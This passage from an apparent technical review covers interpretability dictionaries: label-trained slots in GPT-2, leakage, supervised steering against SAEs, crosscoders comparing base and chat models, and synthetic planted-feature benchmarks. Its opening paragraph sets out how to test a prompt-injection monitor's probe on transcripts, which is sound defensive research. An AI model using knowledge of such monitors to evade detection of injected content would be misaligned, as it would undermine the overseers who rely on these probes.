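Luo and colleagues have most of what they would need to apply this to prompt injections, since their monitor works on finished transcripts. They could replace the injected passage with a harmless one of equal length, leave the later text unchanged, and run the network again. They would then join the original activations up to the end of the injection to the new activations after it, so that information about the injection could reach later tokens only through the dictionary's states. If the probe still detects the injection 200 tokens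 later, the dictionary is carrying the information. If the signal disappears in that test but survives when the network processes the injection and the dictionary's states are reset to zero afterward, the network is carrying it.

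## Latents tied to human labels

When researchers train latents to match human labels, they choose the categories in advance, so anyone can see their hypothesis in the list of labels. A training signal based on token order instead rewards latents for staying steady from one token to the next, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent represents.

### Named slots in GPT-2

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments, fine-tuning GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 invented people. Their dictionary has 10,000 free latents and six reserved latents, or slots, which stand for a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Its input is the activation at the last token of a question, just before GPT-2 answers.

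The dictionary first trains for 100 rounds on reconstruction alone. For another 500 rounds, the loss also includes the labels:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·sparsity + A₁ + 0.01·A₂ + 0.5·A₃

The main label term is a classification loss,

A₁ = −log [ exp s_r / Σ_q exp s_q ]

where s_q is the value of slot q and r is the relation the question asks about. If all six slots are equal, A₁ is log 6, or about 1.79. If the right slot has the value 5 and the others are at 0, it falls to 0.03. Only the differences count, so a value of 9 for the right slot and 4 for the others gives the same loss. A₂ penalises covariance between the slots and the free latents. For A₃, a small extra network reads the right slot's value and tries to predict the first token of the answer.

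Slot accuracy is the share of questions for which the right slot is the most active, averaged over the relations. Guessing would give 17%. At layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers, slot accuracy was 100% on test questions with familiar wording and 91% on questions with new wording, such as "alma mater" in place of "go to college". At layer 0 it was only 24%, so accurate slots depend on the activations as well as the labels.

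Yang and colleagues tested whether the slots affect GPT-2's answers by adding twice the direction of a different slot to the activation. A swap succeeds if GPT-2 then gives the same person's answer for the other relation. For example, when they asked for Grace Wendy Rivera's work city and added the university slot's direction, GPT-2 answered with Rivera's university. The paper's results table gives a success rate of 84.7%. Its abstract gives 94.8%, but the error counts (154 failures in 1,000 trials) fit the lower figure.

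This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the directions. The same direction is used for every person, so it can't contain Rivera's university, and the later layers must have retrieved it. The dictionary's loss also doesn't include GPT-2's output after a swap, so training did not directly reward this result.

Yang and colleagues then removed each label term in turn. For each version, they report swaps at the strength that worked best.

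| Training | Slot accuracy, new wording | Swap success | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Without classification (A₁) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Without covariance penalty (A₂) | 0.69 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Without answer prediction (A₃) | 0.17 | 0.72 | 100 |

Slot accuracy and influence on the output clearly don't have to go together. Without the covariance penalty, the slots still identified most relations, but pushing along them almost never produced the right answer. Without answer prediction, the slots were close to chance at identifying relations, yet most swaps succeeded. The second result is hard to explain, because the classification loss was still in place and should have been enough to make the slots accurate.

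Slot accuracy can also be perfect when slots are active on every question, since it depends only on their ranking. The paper's *mutual information gap* helps to check for this. It is the difference between how much information the most informative and second most informative slots give about a relation, divided by the total uncertainty about that relation. If every slot were on for its own relation and off for the other five, the gap would be about 0.93, treating each relation as a yes-or-no label. The reported average is 0.17, so the value of a single slot is probably a much less clear signal than the perfect ranking suggests.

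The conditions were also favourable because GPT-2 had just learned to answer questions about these six relations, so the labels matched a distinction the task required. In a larger test with 91 relations from a public database, slot accuracy was 98.7% on the training data but 75.7% on new wording or new people.

### Two-step questions

The second task has 60 people and 20 relations. GPT-2 gets a few sentences of facts and then a question such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" It has to name first the mentor and then the mentor's classmate. The mentor slot should be most active at the first step and the classmate slot at the second.

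Slot accuracy was 100% at both steps, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time. An ordinary SAE reached 2.7% at best, and guessing at random among the 60 people would succeed about 1.7% of the time. A linear probe that classified the relations almost perfectly also did worse than the slots.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the intervention, which changes one position in one layer, while GPT-2 uses all the earlier positions to compute the second answer. The slot may therefore hold only one of several copies of the relation. The question still contains the word "classmate", which later layers could read again.

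They also followed the slots while GPT-2 was learning the task. At one step, slot accuracy rose from 38% after 10 rounds of GPT-2's training to 100% after 40. GPT-2's accuracy on held-out questions improved only later, so for a time the slots identified the relation very well even though GPT-2 could not yet use it to answer new questions. They conclude that the network organises the relations before it learns to use them consistently.

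### Other ways to bring in labels

Labels can enter before, during or after the training of the other latents. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with the labels. For each image, one model detects whether a concept such as a beard is present, and another marks where it is. They train an encoder to predict the concept's presence and location from an image classifier's activations, then a decoder to reconstruct the activations from these predictions. After that, they add 36 units not tied to labels to reconstruct the remainder. Because the labelled part is trained first, it can capture anything that a concept shares with its correlates.

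El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) tie every latent to a listed concept in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They wrote 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback". Each concept has ten latent values, which are the same for every prompt that contains the concept and zero for every other prompt. Training adjusts the nonzero values and a decoder to reconstruct the generator's internal representation of each prompt.

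In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use labels only after training the SAE. They study diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. They train an ordinary SAE, freeze its encoder, and then fit a linear map from the latents to a change in the activation. They fit the map to make the image match a text description such as "smiling", as judged by CLIP, without altering the picture much. They then assign the latents with the largest weights in this map to the concept.

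Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used labels to add concepts missing from an SAE's best latents. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP's image encoder and scored each latent in two ways: how well it matched a named concept, and whether activating it on a blank image made a vision-language model name that concept. Only 19% of the latents were above average on both. They kept and froze the best 30,000, then added slots for the wanted concepts that these lacked, with labels from a smaller CLIP model.

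| Source | What the labels describe | When they enter | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Presence and place of each concept | First | 36 units |
| El Harzli and colleagues | Concepts in each prompt | Throughout | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues | Relation in each question | After a first stage without labels | 10,000 or 100,000 latents |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Concepts missing from an SAE | After the SAE's training | 30,000 frozen latents |
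| He and colleagues | Intended change in the image | After the SAE's training | All latents |

The slots that Kulkarni and colleagues added matched their concepts better than the retained latents did (0.32 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1) but steered slightly worse (0.23 against 0.26). The matching comparison somewhat favors the slots, because CLIP models supplied both their labels and the matching score, although the scoring model was larger. The steering comparison somewhat favors the retained latents, which were kept partly because they had good steering scores. The slots do have some steering effect, since they scored above the original SAE's average of 0.20.

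### When a correlate satisfies the label

A latent can score well on a label by tracking something that merely goes along with it. Suppose that a researcher labels beards in 1,000 photographs:

| | Beard | No beard |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 170 | 250 |
| Women | 0 | 580 |

A latent that is active on every man and no woman detects all 170 beards (100%) and is correctly inactive on 580 of the 830 beardless faces (70%). These two rates average to an accuracy of 85%, although the latent has no information about beards beyond the person's gender. Among the men alone, it scores 50%, no better than guessing.

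He and colleagues tested how well a concept's latents could classify images from a set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The best single latent for "no beard" scored 76%, more than the best one for smiling, youth, blond hair or a big nose. Classifying by gender alone would score higher in the example, so we can't tell from the score whether the latent tracks gender or the absence of a beard. With 16 latents per concept, accuracy rose to between 82% and 99%, which suggests that information about each concept is spread over many latents.

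The same problem affects an experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which a network classifies faces as male or female. When the network misclassified a man as a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple", which often corrected the prediction. But in such a network, the direction for "beard" may consist largely of the direction for "male". Learning the beard direction from men's faces alone would remove most of this overlap.

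The researchers checked whether their concepts picked up the background. With face concepts alone, the reconstruction error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large in the background as in the face, while the ratio was about 1 for an earlier method that learns without location labels. This is useful evidence against background correlates, but it doesn't rule out correlates visible in the face, such as gender.

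A short calculation shows how much of a correlate gets into a learned direction. Let a be the direction for blond hair, which has a label, and b the direction for youth, which has none. If youth is present in a share p₁ of the blond examples and a share p₀ of the others, and nothing else in the dictionary accounts for it, the best-fitting direction for the label is

w = a + (p₁ − p₀)b

With shares of 80% and 30%, the direction for blond hair contains half of the direction for youth. Free latents can absorb some of b, but the dictionary of El Harzli and colleagues has no free latents. When they checked the dictionary by eye, changing brown hair to blond worked in every one of more than 50 images, including some with combinations of features missing from the training prompts. They acknowledge that an edit sometimes also changes other parts of the image.

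He and colleagues measure such side effects by dividing the change in the intended attribute by the average change in all the others. For smiling, their edits scored 4.5, and the best of five other editing methods scored 3.4. For the other four attributes in the main comparison, the differences were small compared with the variation among the 32 test images.

An average can hide a large change in one attribute when many others are unaffected. If an edit changes smiling by 2, apparent age by 2 and 19 other attributes not at all, the ratio of the intended change to the average change in the other attributes is 20, which looks excellent even though age changed as much as smiling. The edits also use directions from the supervised map, which were trained to produce the intended change. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about the latents than a successful swap in GPT-2, which pushes along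 the slot's own decoder direction.

### Leakage

A slot can also contain more information than its label. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it is familiar from *concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts a list of human concepts and then bases its final answer on those predictions alone. Suppose the model identifies birds, and a score above 0.5 means "brown wings". If every sparrow scores 0.81 and every wren scores 0.84, the concept is correct in both cases, but the later layers can use the second decimal place to distinguish the species.

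The answer-prediction term of Yang and colleagues directly rewards leakage of this kind. Its input is a single number, the value of the university slot, and its loss falls if that number indicates which university the person attended. In practice, little seems to have leaked. The loss stayed at about 3.4, equivalent to choosing among roughly 30 equally likely tokens. Birth dates begin with the day of the month, so a date would have about this loss if the slot held no information about the person.

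Information can also leak from the slots into the free latents. The covariance penalty discourages this but can't rule it out, because it compares one slot with one free latent at a time. For example, two free latents might each be active on half of all questions, with exactly one active when the question is about a university and both or neither active otherwise. Together they identify university questions perfectly, but neither covaries with the university slot. A probe that reads all the free latents together and can combine them nonlinearly would be a stronger test.

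### Categories the network divides differently

A label may also combine categories that the network represents separately. GPT-2 could represent the six relations with one set of variables for the part of life (birth, study, work) and another for the kind of answer (date, place, institution, subject). "Birth city" would then combine birth and place, sharing birth with "birth date" and place with "work city". A slot could still detect that combination, so slot accuracy could be perfect whether or not GPT-2 represents "birth city" as a single category.

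The failed swaps hint at such a division. In 75% of the failures, GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer but the wrong fact, such as "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy. When Yang and colleagues pushed five times as hard, the success rate fell from 85% to 23%, and the share of failures with the right kind of answer rose to 83%. The slot's direction may therefore mostly represent the kind of answer. Alternatively, a very strong push may overwhelm the information about the person.

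Labels can also omit a distinction that the network makes. The classification loss forces every question into one of the six relations, so a question about someone's favourite food would still activate one slot more than the others. The free latents may capture the missing distinction, but a researcher who reads only the slots won't see it.

A human list can also contain distinctions that a dictionary lacks. Kulkarni and colleagues found latents for 96% of the concepts on a list of common visual concepts, but for only 55% and 73% of those on two longer lists related to the SAE's training images. They see this as a shortcoming of SAEs. Some of the gap may come from the method, which gives each latent only its best-matching name, so one of two near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" could easily go unmatched. In other cases, CLIP may not represent the concept as a separate variable, and a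 latent assigned to it would then be a new combination of things CLIP does represent.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their automatic labels "risk imposing misaligned interpretations onto the target model" and expect better labelling models to reduce this risk. Even perfect labels would not remove it, because a network doesn't have to divide images the way people do.

### Supervised directions against SAEs

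The case for labels rests partly on openness. A list of labels can be wrong in ways that others can check, and the swap test had a definite right answer before anyone ran it. Labels also work well in practice. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared supervised methods with SAEs at detecting concepts in text and at steering two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested from the published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, the supervised methods had 72 responses with the concept and 72 without. The simplest method subtracts one average activation from the other:

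w = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

The method detects the concept by measuring an activation's component along the vector w, and steers by adding a multiple of w. A language model graded each steered response from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three grades, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

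Prompting the model steered it best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection and beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. A new supervised method, which learns one direction for both tasks, was competitive at each. Wu and colleagues also released dictionaries of supervised directions as large as those of SAEs.

The detection test favours supervised methods in two ways. First, if the description of a latent is poor, the SAE is tested on the wrong concept, whereas a supervised method learns whatever the description names. Second, GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept, and the Gemma model wrote those without it. In the formula for correlates, GPT-4o-mini's style therefore has p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0, so w contains the full difference in style as well as the concept. The test set had the same imbalance, but it also included difficult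 negatives written by GPT-4o-mini, which limit this advantage.

Defenders of SAEs have focused on how to choose latents. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used human labels to select them in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. After filtering out rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the output, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

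On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. The comparison isn't exact, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while Wu and colleagues used the same strength for all, and because the tags are simpler than many descriptions of latents. Prompting also improved with the tags. But on the grade for the concept alone, the selected latents scored nearly as well as prompting, while randomly chosen latents with their published descriptions did not.

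They also question the grader, which sometimes scored the concept zero in text that was clearly about it. In a small trial, students tended to give higher grades than a language model, but neither clearly favoured a particular method.

When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter for effect on the output, performance fell only modestly, so latents chosen just for tracking a tag usually steered towards it as well. Steering success doesn't by itself validate a label. Neither does high accuracy, which is why some researchers also train on random labels as a control. But these latents came from an SAE trained without tags, so the tags could not have created them, though they could lead researchers to misname them.

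## Latents learned from paired inputs or paired models

Instead of labelling concepts, a researcher can collect pairs of texts or pairs of models and let a dictionary find what differs within them.

### Encoding the difference between two texts

The Sparse Shift Autoencoders of Joshi and colleagues encode the difference between two texts' activations, δ = z̃ − z. The encoder r and the decoder q are both linear apart from an offset. Nothing sets negative values to zero, so a latent can record a change in either direction. Training solves

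minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

where E is the average over pairs and ‖·‖₀ counts the latents that aren't zero. In practice, the L1 norm replaces the count. The idea is that two texts usually differ in fewer concepts than either text contains.

Joshi and colleagues prove that each latent then matches one changing concept, up to order and scale. The proof assumes that

- the activation is a linear function of the concepts;
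- the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there are no more of them than the activation has entries;
- the dictionary has one latent per changing concept, and β equals the true average number of changes;
- for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and some the second but not the first;
- when several concepts change at once, the amounts vary continuously.

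Without the limit on active latents, the method recovers the concepts only as a linear mixture. The theorem allows all but one of the concepts to change in every pair, so the changes don't have to be few. The fourth condition matters most in practice, and it is hard to check without already knowing the concepts.

### When two properties always change together

Suppose an activation contains p·a + l·b, where p is a reply's politeness, l is its length, and a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. A researcher rewrites curt replies as polite ones, and every rewrite adds one unit of politeness and two of length. The difference between the activations in each pair is then a + 2b, and one latent along that direction reconstructs every difference exactly. No method can separate a from b using these pairs, because they contain no information about either direction alone.

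The researcher was studying politeness and will probably call the latent "politeness". Scaled to length one, its direction is 0.45a + 0.89b. A reply that is one unit more polite but the same length moves the activation by 0.45 along this direction. A reply that is two units longer but equally polite moves it by 1.79, four times as far. Steering with the latent adds both properties, so its whole effect on the output could come from length, as it came from grammar in the legal text example. Length is a realistic confound, since it also differed between the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

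Real rewrites vary more than this. Politeness might rise by 1 and length by 3 in one pair, and by 2 and 1 in another. The differences then spread across the plane of a and b, and almost any two directions in that plane can reconstruct every pair with two active latents, so sparsity doesn't determine which two to use. An additional assumption might, such as statistical independence between the two amounts, but the researcher would have to supply it.

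If we add pairs that differ only in length, one latent along b can describe them, so sparsity favours b as one of the two directions. The other latent could still lie along a + 2b, because a rewrite that changes politeness by p and length by l would have the code (p, l − 2p), which also uses two latents. This latent's value measures politeness correctly, but steering with it still lengthens the reply. Only pairs that differ in politeness at equal length determine its direction.

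Even pairs of all three kinds can fail if the amounts of change never vary. For example, if one pair has changes (1, 2), one has (0, 2) and one has (1, 0), latents along a and b need four active values in total to describe these changes, and so do latents along a + 2b and b.

### What the experiments test

Joshi and colleagues trained their autoencoders on final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-70M. They matched latents with known concepts and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table gives some of the Gemma results. Gemma Scope is a public set of SAEs trained on general text, and the linear probe is trained on the concept labels.

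| Pairs | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one concept (language) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

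The advantage is largest for the correlated concepts. But no pair in that set changes both concepts, so the pairs themselves separate them. This is a good demonstration of what well-chosen pairs can do, but it doesn't test the case of politeness and length. The word sets are also small, with roughly 100 to 200 samples. On longer texts, the advantage over Gemma Scope is mostly modest, the probe does better, and the score for biographies varied widely between runs.

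To test steering, they learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. The direction still worked, whereas directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. They also steered Gemma with a gender latent on prompts about stereotypically male jobs, such as the CEO of a start-up. The latent produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than its Gemma Scope counterpart. However, gender and profession tend to go together in biographies, and counting pronouns can't show whether the direction also moves the text towards different professions.

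Real texts differ in an unknown number of concepts, so the researchers gave the dictionary as many latents as the activation has entries. When they increased the number of latents beyond the number of changing concepts, the match with the concepts fell substantially but steering improved. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that the latents have separated the concepts. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that any two texts drawn at random can form a pair. Such pairs are easy to collect, but the collection they come from may well vary in more ways than an activation has entries, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

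### Comparing a base model with its chat version

A *crosscoder* pairs models or layers instead of texts. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To study chat-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor (the base model) into an assistant, researchers run both versions on the same text. The encoder combines the two activations into a single code f, and each latent has one decoder direction per model:

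x̂_base = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,base

x̂_chat = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,chat

(plus an offset for each model). The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and a penalty,

λ·Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖)

A latent that helps to reconstruct only the chat model has no use for a base direction, so the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. Researchers therefore use the lengths of the two directions to decide where a latent belongs:

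Δ = ½·[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Equal lengths give 0.5, and a base direction of length zero gives 1. Researchers commonly call a latent "chat-only" if its value is 0.9 or higher.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each of the two specific groups had between four and five thousand latents. Most of these had no obvious interpretation, though a natural reading of the counts is that fine-tuning added a few thousand concepts and removed about as many.

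### How the penalty makes shared latents look specific

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the loss partly causes the clean separation. They describe two ways a concept present in both models can end up with a chat-only latent.

In *complete shrinkage*, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes it there. Suppose its strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the latent's value is 1 and λ is 0.6. Minimising (1 − d)² + 0.6d gives a length of 0.7 for the chat model. The same calculation gives zero for the base model, because the penalty for any positive length exceeds the gain in reconstruction. So Δ is 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85. A penalty on the combined length, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), would shrink both directions in proportion and keep their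 ratio at 0.3. Lindsey and colleagues had considered this penalty but thought it better suited to work where model-specific features don't matter.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one concept between two latents. For example, a concept might have the same direction and strength in both models and be present in both on 80 inputs, in the chat model alone on 10 and in the base model alone on another 10. The accurate dictionary has a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. If each direction has length one, its penalty is 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 (times λ). A dictionary with only a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each active on 90 inputs, has the same penalty and needs one latent fewer. But its "chat-only" latent represents a concept that the base model also has on 80 of those 90 inputs.

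To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how well a latent's chat direction fits the activations of each model. For the base model, they find the scale β_base that minimises

Σₓ ‖β·f(x)·d_chat − x_base‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. It should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the decoupling example, the concept is present in the base model on 80 of the 90 inputs that activate the latent, so ν is about 0.89. They call the method *latent scaling*. They can also distinguish decoupling from complete shrinkage by applying it separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. The concept is in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents reconstruct it, and in the error after complete shrinkage.

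The comparison covers crosscoders trained with the L1 penalty and with the BatchTopK rule on five pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if the lengths of its directions make it look specific to one model but its ν is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
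| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it avoids the pressure that causes complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active latents. In the example, the accurate dictionary needs 100 activations and the split one needs 180. Although BatchTopK produces fewer specific latents, more of its latents passed a strict version of the diagnostic (ratios below 0.2). Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK passed, compared with 13 from L1.

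Minder and colleagues also tested the labels against the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of a response, adding every latent closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder, so both contain about the same information. They then split the 3,176 latents in half by Δ. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half 6%. With L1, the higher-Δ half did no better than the other, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling nearly matched BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the change, but ranking its latents by Δ selected the wrong ones.

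BatchTopK also introduces a bias, in favour of shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ahead of one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models could therefore mean that fine-tuning added no new concepts, or that BatchTopK excluded a few weak ones. A variant that chose the active latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased.

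Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved latent can't help to reconstruct the other model, so the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in advance. They therefore check exclusivity without the crosscoder, using a separately trained linear map to translate a latent's direction into the other model and a judge to compare the effects of steering in both. Steering effects failed to transfer more often for the reserved latents than for the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. One reserved latent, in Llama, drives claims of American superiority. A poor map could also cause poor transfer, but the same map translated the shared latents of both crosscoders about equally well.

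Not all pairs of models produce three clear groups of latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The study finds no clear division and places its cut-offs at about 0.3 and 0.7. The number of latents counted as specific to one model therefore depends a good deal on where the researcher sets the cut-offs.

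### What else differs between the two models

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still reflect something other than what the researcher wanted to study. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on the special tokens that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Chat-tuning teaches a model both to handle this format and to be helpful or refuse harmful requests. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone, the resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of the latents.

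Connor Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the same two Gemma models, using data without the chat format. In that crosscoder, 1.6% of latents were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues think the missing format may explain part of the difference, although Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder was also much smaller.

The chat model evidently relies on the formatting tokens, so the latents for them aren't imposed. They show that chat-tuning changed more than the assistant's values. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different inputs. Among the L1 latents, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different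 inputs, so the models may share a concept but apply it differently.

### Presence and importance across checkpoints

A crosscoder can also compare *checkpoints*, saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models and used the length of a latent's direction at each checkpoint to measure how strongly the feature was present. Most features that weren't present from the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and lasted for most of the remaining checkpoints.

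A latent's presence was a poor guide to how much it contributed. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent helped the smaller model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three latents that detect the phrase between subject and verb were each the largest contributor at different points in training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, turn this distinction into a measure. They start from the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A latent's *indirect effect* (IE) at a checkpoint is how much this difference rises when they set the latent to zero, so a positive value means that the latent was helping. They estimate it from gradients, because running every ablation would take too long. The *relative indirect effect* is then the checkpoint's share of the total:

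RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

Suppose a latent has directions of equal length at two checkpoints, but ablating it changes the log-probability difference by 0.02 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.38 at the later one. Measured by length, the latent is equally present at both, but the later checkpoint accounts for 95% of the combined effect.

Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A latent for the word piece "man" has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at these checkpoints, and one for prepositions has 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, detectors for particular word pieces became less important and detectors for grammatical categories became more important. Many of these changes came after 4 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement had already levelled off.

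The measure improves on direction length but still depends on it. The indirect effect is roughly the latent's value times the later layers' response to its direction, so a direction of length zero has no effect. The loss that Bayazit and colleagues give contains the same summed penalty that causes complete shrinkage. A latent for compound nouns has shares of 0.00, 1.00 and 0.00 at the three checkpoints, which could mean that the model used the concept only at the middle one, or that the penalty shrank weaker versions to zero at the other two. Latent scaling would help distinguish these explanations.

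Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a latent that harms the prediction early and helps it equally later looks evenly shared. The effects are measured on subject-verb agreement, so a latent with no effect there may still matter for another task.

### Varying the pairs

The most direct way to test a latent learned from paired texts is to make new pairs that break the correlation in the original ones. In the politeness example, a rewrite that adds one unit of politeness and removes one unit of length should raise a politeness latent, but it changes the merged latent by 0.45 − 0.89 = −0.44. The transfer from occupations to household objects is a weaker version of this test. It shows that the French direction doesn't depend on words for occupations, but the direction could still depend on accents, spelling or anything else that changes whenever English becomes French.

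The researcher can also test the latent on pairs without the contrast, such as replies that are equally polite but differ in length, subject or wording. If the "politeness" latent changes as much between these as between polite and curt replies, it is responding to something else. Such pairs are also useful in training, as the example with length showed, because properties that otherwise change with politeness vary while politeness stays the same.

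For paired models, the simplest control is to compare a model with itself. Every chat-only latent would then be an artefact, and such latents can appear because splitting a shared latent in two doesn't increase the L1 penalty. A closer match to a real comparison is to compare the base model with a copy trained further on ordinary text, for about as long as the chat-tuning took. The number of "specific" latents in that comparison gives a baseline for the real one. Another copy, trained on unremarkable content in the chat format, would show how many latents come from the format alone.

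These comparisons can rule out only the alternatives that researchers thought to vary. A latent shown not to track length may still track formality, or the habits of whoever wrote the polite replies, instead of politeness.

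## Testing recovery with planted features

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check whether a dictionary has recovered them. With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves, add them up into artificial activations, train a dictionary on those activations alone, and compare its latents with the features they chose.

### Building the data

The recipe in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) starts with N random unit vectors in a D-dimensional space. When N is larger than D, the vectors can't all be orthogonal, so the features overlap, as they supposedly do in a language model.

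Each feature also has a firing rate, the share of samples in which it is active. For each sample, the generator draws a normally distributed number for every feature and activates the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. A threshold of 1.64, for example, gives a firing rate of 5%. If the numbers for two features are positively correlated, the features tend to appear together.

Next comes the hierarchy. "Dog" may be active only if "animal" is, so the generator sets "dog" to zero in every other sample. This would make dogs too rare, so the generator raises their initial rate to compensate. If animals should appear in 20% of samples and dogs in 5%, the initial rate for dogs is 25%, because 25% of 20% is 5%. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", can exclude each other. Finally, each active feature i gets a random strength cᵢ, and the activation is

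x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and b is a fixed offset.

### Scoring directions and timing

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures whether a dictionary has found the right directions. It uses the absolute cosine between each latent's direction wⱼ and each planted direction dᵢ. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

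MCC = (1/min(L, N)) · Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where L is the number of latents.

The F1 score measures whether latents are active at the right times. For one latent and one feature, it is

F1 = 2 × (samples with both active) / (samples with the latent active + samples with the feature active)

Suppose we plant three orthogonal features, A, B and C. The first latent points along A, the second along 0.8A + 0.6B, and the third along 0.6B + 0.8C. The last four columns of the table use made-up counts from 100 samples. "Nearest" means the planted feature with the highest cosine similarity to the latent.

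| Latent | Cosine with A, B, C | Nearest | Latent active | Nearest active | Both active | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
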